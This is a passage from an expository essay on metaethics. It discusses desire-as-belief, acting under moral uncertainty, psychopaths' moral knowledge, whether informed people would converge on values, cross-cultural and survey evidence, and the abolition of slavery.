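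Campbell's reply conflicts with a result Lewis published in 1976. Suppose P(G) equals P(H | A) in every rational state. If Ben learns H, his credence in H given A becomes 1, so his credence in G does too. If he learns that H is false, both become 0. His credence in G must therefore have equaled his credence in H before he learned either. That means P(H | A) = P(H), so the river's survival has no bearing on whether a good state of affairs obtains. Campbell answers that this is a different argument from the one Lewis used against desire-as-belief, and that the 1976 result is controversial. He also lets H vary from one agent to another, so even if he is right, Anna and Ben may be measuring outcomes against different standards.

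### The consequences for moral realism

Lewis's argument is less of a threat to realism about value than Graham Oddie thought. Oddie argued that it was unsound, but thought that if it were sound it would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism. The argument doesn't depend on what G means, so every step would still go through if we replaced "the river's survival is good" with "the river's survival is good for Ben" or "the river's survival would satisfy Ben's considered desires". Piller concludes that Lewis's argument proves too much. It would also refute egoism, and even the decision theorist's claim that rational people want to do whatever they believe has the highest expected utility.

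Realists who are also externalists can ignore the argument. Boyd and Brink think a person could know that something is good and be indifferent to it, so their view doesn't require credences about goodness to match desires.

A proof of desire-as-belief would not establish realism either. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that every claim about what is good might be false. An error theorist could therefore accept the thesis, though she would have to add that a rational person who knew the truth about value would desire nothing. A Humean could also accept it as a requirement of rationality, because a belief and a desire can be required to go together and still be separate states.

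Lewis's theorem does rule out one simple view. On that view, each outcome has a fixed proposition about its goodness, and a rational person's credence in that proposition always equals their desire for the outcome, while invariance holds and people conditionalize on whatever they learn. A realist can give up that view and accept Broome's formula with an objective measure of goodness. Ben would then be irrational if he became confident that rivers matter less than he had thought but still wanted the river just as much. But people can be irrational, so Ben might accept the evidence and keep his −15. A Humean will also ask why the mismatch is irrational if Ben's other desires are coherent.

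### Acting on uncertain moral beliefs

All these theses assume that moral beliefs come in degrees. *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements* defends this assumption with two versions of the trolley problem. In one, you can save five people from a runaway train by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can save them only by pushing a man off a bridge into the train's path. About 70 per cent of people think it is permissible to pull the switch but not to push the man. The paper's author agrees, but after long reflection also finds it plausible that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

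These three judgements can't all be true. But someone can rationally have a credence of 2/3 in each, by assigning a probability of 1/3 to each of the three ways exactly one could be false. On this view, the author's position is a reasonable response to misleading evidence, like thinking that each ticket in a lottery will probably lose while knowing that one will win.

How certain you are that an act is wrong is different from how wrong you think it is. You can be equally certain that lying and murder are wrong and still think murder is much worse. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that this is a problem for expressivists. If they use the strength of an attitude to explain how bad someone thinks murder is, they need something else to explain how certain the person is.

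Ines, a councillor in Anna and Ben's town, is unsure which moral theory is true. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that someone in her position should consider both how probable each theory is and how much is at stake according to it. Each theory gives every option a degree of choiceworthiness, meaning how strongly the reasons favour choosing it. Where the theories share a scale, on their view, Ines should multiply an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

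Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts people first and 0.4 in a theory that gives great weight to wild places:

| Option | People-first theory | Wild-places theory | Expected choiceworthiness | The same, with the second theory's scale halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: build the dam | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B: leave the river alone | 0 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| C: build a flood wall set back from the banks | 8 | 18 | 12 | 8.4 |

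If A and B are the only options, Ines should choose B, although she thinks the theory that favours it is probably false. Halving the second theory's scale makes A the better choice, by 6 to 4. Each theory's numbers show how it ranks options and the relative sizes of the differences between them, but not how its units compare with another theory's. Adding Anna's utilities to Ben's raises the same problem.

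MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that some theories can share a scale. For theories that can't, they recommend stretching or shrinking each scale until the theories have the same variance, a measure of how far numbers spread from their average. With only two options, this makes the gap between the options the same size under both theories, so the choice always follows the more probable theory and Ines should choose A. The flood wall makes the choice of scale much less important, because it has the highest total if we multiply the second theory's numbers by anything between a sixth and six.

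A shared scale can also give an improbable theory too much influence. If Ines had a credence of 0.001 in a theory that gave some option a choiceworthiness of a million, that theory would add 1,000 to the option's total and outweigh everything else in the table. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that tiny chances of enormous value cause the same problem when people are uncertain only about facts.

The calculation takes Ines's credences, 0.6 and 0.4, as inputs, and she could follow it just as well if she had chosen them at random. It does show that moral evidence would be useful to her. If A and B were her only options and she could find out which theory was true before voting, her expected result would be 14 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20) instead of 8. But the calculation doesn't show which observations, if any, would be more probable on one theory than on the other.

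Ines must also care about the result. If she wants only to protect the value of her own house, she can agree that B has the higher expected choiceworthiness and still vote for A.

### Psychopaths and moral knowledge

If moral judgements necessarily motivate, nobody can sincerely judge that an act is wrong and be completely indifferent to doing it. Psychopaths seem to be counterexamples. Clinicians usually identify them with a checklist that covers traits such as callousness, lack of remorse and impulsiveness, along with a history of antisocial behaviour.

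In an influential 1995 study, the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders. He asked them about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, think that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it but that talking would not. The psychopaths made much less of this distinction. They tended to say that both kinds of act would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they may have been trying to show how well they had learned the rules.

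In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser reached a different conclusion in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy volunteers. Some dilemmas involved harming a person through direct physical contact, such as pushing the man off the bridge, and others involved less personal harm, such as pulling the switch. All three groups thought personal harm less permissible, even when it would save more lives, and the psychopaths' pattern of judgements did not differ from the others'.

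With so few psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. If psychopaths' average judgements had differed from the other offenders' by half a standard deviation, a standard test would have detected this only about three times in ten. Dilemmas are also a poor test of whether someone knows right from wrong, because thoughtful people disagree about the answers. The researchers tested judgements but did not measure whether psychopaths care. They inferred the second half of the title from what is known about how psychopaths behave. In 2012, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that psychopaths with low anxiety were more willing than other prisoners to approve of personal harm, which casts doubt on the first half of the title as well.

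Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to address Blair's worry about faking in a study of 109 imprisoned offenders, also published in 2012. The offenders had to pick out the acts that would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and they knew in advance how many such acts there were, so they couldn't just call everything morally wrong. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some components of the score did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded only that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

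Later reviews also found less of a deficit than Blair's study had suggested. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that psychopathy had a correlation of only about 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas, which is less than 3 per cent of the variation between people, and about 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. In 2020, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed research that used the standard checklist and found little support for the common belief that people with high scores have no conscience. These findings are a problem for both sides of the philosophical argument, including externalists who cite psychopaths, because their case requires psychopaths to know what is right and be indifferent to it.

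One way internalists can interpret the evidence is through R. M. Hare's view that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what others call wrong. An offender could do well on Aharoni's task this way, since knowing what most people consider wrong is enough. This is a fair criticism of the task. But if internalists count a judgement as sincere only when it motivates, no experiment could count against them.

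They can also point out that their view requires only a little motivation. A robber may have felt some reluctance that a stronger desire overcame, just as Ben's sympathy for his neighbours gives him some motive to support the dam. And on Smith's weaker version, an unmoved psychopath may be irrational. Psychopaths often plan badly and act against their own interests, so this is plausible for many of them, but hardly for a patient and successful fraudster.

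Most of these studies compare what different groups already think. To find out whether a new moral belief would change what Ben wants, researchers would have to persuade people that something was wrong, check that they sincerely believed it, and then see whether they behaved differently when they thought nobody was watching.

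## Would better-informed people agree?

If everyone in Anna and Ben's town learned every relevant fact and reasoned without mistakes, would they want the same things? Michael Smith expected fully rational people to do so. His claim could be about human beings, who share much of their biology and have to live together, or about every possible reasoner. Surveys and experiments provide evidence about the narrower claim, but for the broader one we have mainly thought experiments.

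### Every possible mind

Yudkowsky argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that no argument could convince every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, so accepting an argument is a physical event. He imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts some argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. Just when the transistor would output +3 volts, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. The argument could convince this second mind only if something that nobody built into it stopped him.

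Utility theory provides a better example than the grey man, because a machine that outputs "no" may not have understood the argument. If a set of preferences satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so does its exact reverse. So for any coherent agent who wants rivers to survive, there could be an equally coherent agent who wants them destroyed and reasons just as well about dams.

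In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Is Morality Given?*, Subhan thinks morality is a matter of preference, and Obert thinks it is independent of what anyone prefers. Yudkowsky warns that neither speaks for him. Subhan describes the Space Cannibals, aliens who evolved from carnivores and enjoy killing. They keep their oaths, which holds their society together, but when they execute someone for a traffic offence, they bid for the right to tear out his throat. According to Subhan, no fact or argument could persuade them that murder is wrong, or that they should change themselves to see that it is.

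Obert says the Cannibals are mistaken. When Subhan asks which step of their reasoning is wrong, Obert guesses that they have "a bad axiom". Subhan then asks whether humans might have the bad axiom instead. Obert reluctantly agrees that if moral truths don't depend on anyone's preferences, we could have been born unable to recognise them. This is uncomfortable for a realist to admit, but it doesn't contradict realism.

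### Minds that reject induction

Realists can reply that the argument would count equally against science, and Yudkowsky himself supplies an example. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of red balls and two to the number of draws, giving a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. Another mind could obey Bayes' rule and arrive at 2/7 if it had been certain from the start that the barrel held six balls of each colour, since two red and five white would then be left.

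A stranger mind could expect whatever has happened often to stop happening soon, and grow more confident in this method whenever its predictions failed. No observation could persuade it to change, but we wouldn't conclude that there is no fact about the colour of the next ball drawn. Failing to persuade some possible mind therefore doesn't show that a claim is false or merely a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky likewise says that objectivity can't depend on arguments that would compel every physically possible mind.

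In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) makes a similar point about people. He accepts that no method of settling moral disputes is guaranteed to convince whoever is wrong. That person may be stupid, have crazy views about evidence, or refuse to listen. Realists can accept all this, because they never claimed that every mistaken person can be corrected.

But a mind that expects the opposite of what it has seen will usually fail to get what it wants, whatever that is. For example, it won't go back to the bush that fed it yesterday. The Space Cannibals, by contrast, can predict the world as well as we can, and they reach Earth in spaceships. Most minds that can look after themselves in a complicated world would probably use induction, but we have no similar reason to expect them to condemn murder. A realist can answer that practical success tests beliefs about means,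 so it can't show that an end is bad. She then needs another reason to think that the Cannibals' axiom is the bad one, rather than ours.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes William Tolhurst's attempt to draw a sceptical conclusion from merely possible disagreements. He assumed that for any moral belief, someone could share all the believer's non-moral beliefs, reason equally well and still believe the opposite. He also assumed that nobody's belief is justified if a person who is similar in every relevant way could reject it. If moral beliefs are what realists take them to be, it follows that none of them is justified. A realist could answer that some people have a special ability to detect moral truths, though Tolhurst thought this assumption would be a significant drawback. The realist could also say that the same evidence can justify different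 beliefs. Anyone who thinks that Anna's 0.3 and Ben's 0.7 were both reasonable starting points already accepts something similar for beliefs about dams.

### Morals in 60 societies

One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue suggested that aliens might share some of our values, because those values solve problems that any intelligent species with a culture would face. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a related theory on human societies, that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property.

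They searched ethnographic records from 60 societies and found 962 moral judgements about these kinds of behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where someone who stole openly could win admiration for not fearing the owner. Most of the seven morals appeared in most of the societies, and *Is it good to cooperate?* reports that they were equally common in every region of the world. In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used software to analyse the moral vocabulary in accounts of another 196 societies, and again found most of the seven in most places.

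Curry and colleagues also list earlier studies with similar results. In one, people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia largely agreed on which offences were more serious. In another, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies.

This is good evidence that human morals don't vary without limit, but it tells us less about terminal values. An ethnographer who writes that people praise bravery may not know whether they praise it for its own sake or because brave neighbours keep raiders away. The researchers explain these morals by their usefulness, but people can value something for its own sake even if they evolved to value it because it was useful. Parents value their children in this way. To find out whether people value bravery for its own sake, we would have to remove its usual benefit and see whether they still approved of it,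 as the promise of a fish farm tested Ben's love of the river.

The study also recorded what people approve of, but not how they rank those things. People in Chuuk may have valued both courage and property, and admired the thief because they cared more about courage. Similarly, an ethnographer would list the same values for Anna and Ben, although the two weigh them differently.

### Disagreement when the facts are fixed

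In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to choose between such values. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and decided which of two groups it should kill. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each scenario stated who would die under each choice, which left little room for disagreement about consequences.

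On the whole, people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. The researchers compared 130 countries and found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America. Participants found the website themselves, and young, educated men were overrepresented, so these results may not describe whole populations.

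Beliefs about means could still have affected the choices. Participants from countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. They may have cared less about obeying the law, or thought that crossing against the lights is little evidence of someone's character in a city where everybody does it. Similarly, people who saved a child instead of a pensioner may have wanted to save as many years of life as possible. Researchers could test this by adding that the child is ill and will live no longer than the pensioner. If the clusters still differed after many such changes, that would be fairly good evidence that they have different terminal values.

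The American philosopher Richard Brandt had looked for such a difference in the 1950s, when he studied the Hopi people of Arizona. They seemed less troubled than white Americans by children who hurt captured birds in play. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. He concluded that the two groups had different basic moral attitudes. But he could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about, and other philosophers have disputed his conclusion.

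John Doris and Alexandra Plakias made a similar argument from research on the American South. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found that white southern men were more likely than northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult, but not of violence in general. In one experiment, an assistant bumped into students at the University of Michigan and swore at them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79 per cent in insulted southerners and 33 per cent in insulted northerners.

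In another study, Cohen and Nisbett sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who said he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North, but not when the applicant had instead stolen cars. These replies are better evidence of a moral difference than the cortisol results, because someone can be furious about an insult without thinking that violence would be right.

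Cohen and Nisbett trace the difference to settlers from herding regions, such as parts of Scotland, where a reputation for violent revenge protected a family's animals. Southerners may therefore have inherited a terminal value that began as a means. But some may still believe that people who ignore insults get cheated or robbed, which would make their disagreement with northerners partly factual. To test this, we could ask whether they would still object to ignoring an insult that nobody else would ever hear of.

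Doris and Plakias tentatively suggest that this disagreement might survive even if everyone knew all the facts. Realists can reply that neither side has reflected enough. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement*, a 2023 dissertation, answers that reflective equilibrium probably wouldn't lead people to agree. It adds that agreement reached only under idealised conditions would not give actual people the access to moral facts that these realists want.

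Enoch is a realist, but he finds it overwhelmingly unlikely that all moral disagreement would disappear if everyone got the facts right. Teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would not make him support human rights. Enoch thinks self-interest explains much of the disagreement that would remain. For example, the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Anyone who agreed would have to give up most of their belongings or admit to behaving terribly, so most people have a strong motive to disagree even if the argument is sound. This would also explain why mathematicians agree more than moralists do, since people usually have little at stake in whether a theorem is true. But anti-realists can also accept that interests influence moral views, because interests could influence what people value.

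### Agreement among philosophers

Philosophers have more time than most people to reflect on moral questions, and their colleagues are quick to point out mistakes. David Bourget and David Chalmers questioned 1,785 of them in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. These are the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are there objective moral facts? | Moral realism 62, anti-realism 26 |
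| Which kind of moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37, deontology 32, consequentialism 31 |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75, yes 18 |
| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Yes 82, no 13 |

In the first version of the survey, in 2009, 56 per cent favoured moral realism and 28 per cent favoured anti-realism. The majority is evidence for realism if philosophers reached it by weighing arguments. It is weaker evidence if people who already believe in moral facts are more likely to become philosophers, or if students tend to adopt their teachers' views. A survey of people who are already philosophers can't separate these explanations, but comparing the same people's views before and after their studies would help.

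Most of these philosophers think there are moral facts, but they disagree about what those facts are. The three kinds of moral theory in the table attracted roughly equal support, even though their supporters have read many of the same books. Parfit thought it was too early to give up hope of agreement, because people have worked on ethics without religious constraints for only a short time.

The larger majorities on practical questions don't necessarily reflect shared terminal values. Philosophers might oppose capital punishment because courts convict innocent people and executions don't seem to prevent many murders. We could test this by asking whether they would still oppose it if it saved many lives and courts never made mistakes.

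These majorities also affect a sceptical argument by the philosopher Sarah McGrath. She holds that your belief isn't knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than to think you are. She applies this to controversial issues such as capital punishment and eating meat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2025 study by Boespflug as a sign that clear majorities exist on several such issues. If so, people in the majority may have more reason to think their opponents are wrong than to think they themselves are, and McGrath's argument would then cover fewer beliefs than she supposed.

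### What happens when people learn more

In 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. They assigned the students at random to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

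The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among those who had studied meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. So the class seems to have changed what some students did as well as what they said.

But it doesn't follow that the class changed their terminal values. The students read a moral argument that included facts about factory farms. Some may always have thought it wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, and learned only how the animals live. Others may have come to care more about animals. In a follow-up, all the students read the argument and half also watched film of factory farms. The share who thought that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and watching the film made no detectable difference. Among students whose receipts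 the researchers could obtain, meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases.

The film result suggests that vivid images weren't necessary, but it doesn't separate facts from values, because everyone had read about the farms. Researchers could first test what students already knew about farming. If the best-informed students changed as much as the rest, new information probably wouldn't explain the change.

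Students can also cut down on meat without changing their view of animals. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave students a lecture about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The students became about five percentage points less likely to buy a meal with meat, and a later study found that the effect had lasted three years. Most of them probably already cared about the climate or their own health, so the lecture is more likely to have changed their beliefs about how to protect these things than how much they valued them.

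Correcting a factual belief often has no such effect. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In seven survey experiments that Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin published in 2019, giving people the correct figure improved their estimates but hardly changed their attitudes to immigration. The number of immigrants may never have been people's reason for their view, and they may have had other factual beliefs, for example about wages or crime, that nobody corrected. The experiments therefore don't show that these attitudes express terminal values.

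Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva (2015) gave Americans information about incomes and taxes. The information made them much more concerned about inequality but had little effect on which policies they supported. The researchers think this was partly because people didn't trust the government, which is itself a belief about means. The exception was the estate tax. Support for it roughly doubled when people learned how few families pay it, presumably because many had thought it fell on families like theirs.

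The dam example shows another reason new information may leave a policy view unchanged. Suppose a neighbour of Ben's would support the dam only if her credence that it would work were above 0.9. A single finding from the engineers raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.75, so she still opposes it. A survey would show that neither she nor Ben had changed sides. But if we asked them to suppose the dam was certain to work, she would support it and he wouldn't. Researchers who want to learn about terminal values should therefore ask what people would choose if the facts were settled, though people may be bad at predicting this.

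### The abolition of slavery

Experiments like these last for weeks or a few years, but some moral changes take centuries. The standard example is slavery, which many societies once accepted and almost nobody now defends. It is also Yudkowsky's main example in *The Meaning of Right*, where he doubts that the earliest slaveholders even claimed that slaves were better off enslaved.

Smith thought that past moral agreements are a reason to expect more agreement among rational people in future. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this the Historical Thesis and examines whether history supports it. Smith's inference depends on how people came to agree. If evidence and argument persuaded them, more of both might settle other disputes. If the agreement came mainly from conquest or economic change, it is weak evidence of what rational people would think.

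Some of the change came from learning facts. In the 1780s, British campaigners published a plan of the slave ship *Brookes*, which showed hundreds of people packed together below deck. Many people who bought sugar had known little about such ships. If they already thought it wrong to treat people like that, they could turn against the trade without changing their terminal values. But plantation owners knew far more about slavery than the campaigners' readers and were among the last to give it up. Self-interest is an obvious explanation. Enoch remarks that it would have been surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had seen nothing wrong with it.

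Other arguments appealed to consistency. The campaigners distributed a medallion showing a man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" This could persuade someone who already thought that nobody should enslave his brothers. But people can restore consistency by giving up either of two conflicting views, as Savage could with his preferences. In 1848, the American senator John C. Calhoun defended slavery by rejecting the claim that all men are created equal.

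Force and money also helped end slavery. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, and slavery ended in the American South because its defenders lost a war. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million. Later generations grew up where slavery was illegal and respectable people condemned it. Many of them probably had different terminal values from their great-grandparents, but not necessarily because anyone had persuaded them by argument.

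In ancient Rome, some freed slaves went on to own slaves themselves. They knew from experience how bad their own enslavement had been, but still didn't conclude that nobody should be a slave. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks experience alone revealed the wrongness of slavery, though a realist can again attribute it to self-interest.

We could learn more if many isolated societies had abolished slavery independently, because they would be unlikely to have copied one another or lost the same wars. But modern abolition spread partly through British diplomacy and naval power, so the agreement of nearly every country today is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent discoveries would be.

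### Convergence and realism

Agreement about terminal values among all well-informed people would not prove moral realism, because shared biology could also explain it. Almost everyone likes sweet food, and biologists can explain this without supposing that sweetness is objectively good. The same could be true of why people everywhere love their children and hate being enslaved. Agreement with the Space Cannibals would be stronger evidence, because they evolved separately, but it might still arise because both species had to solve the same problems of cooperation.

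Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 that there are objective moral facts that careful people can discover. You think the probability that well-informed people would agree is 0.9 if there are such facts and 0.6 if there aren't, because human nature alone might produce agreement. Learning that they would agree should raise your credence only to 0.6. Learning that they wouldn't agree should lower it to 0.2, since the probabilities of disagreement are 0.1 and 0.4.

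Persistent disagreement could be strong evidence against moral facts that careful people can discover. It is weaker evidence against moral realism in general, because moral facts might exist but be hard to discover. If you thought agreement was equally likely whether or not such hidden facts existed, disagreement wouldn't be evidence either way. Enoch admits that moral facts nobody could know would be very little comfort to a realist. He also accepts that realists lose one possible argument if people don't agree, but his own main argument is based on deliberation and doesn't depend on agreement.

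The usual objection from disagreement is that some moral disputes would remain even if nobody was ignorant, biased or bad at reasoning, so we can't know the moral facts even if they exist. Risberg and Tersman argue that this objection fails as it stands, because it requires assumptions about knowledge that are incompatible with such disputes. They offer a revised version that avoids the problem.

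Anti-realists also need an argument from disagreement that doesn't undermine their own view. If lasting disagreement among careful, well-informed people showed that a question had no true answer, the split over moral realism in the PhilPapers survey would suggest that there is no fact about whether realism is true. But anti-realists want to say that it is false.
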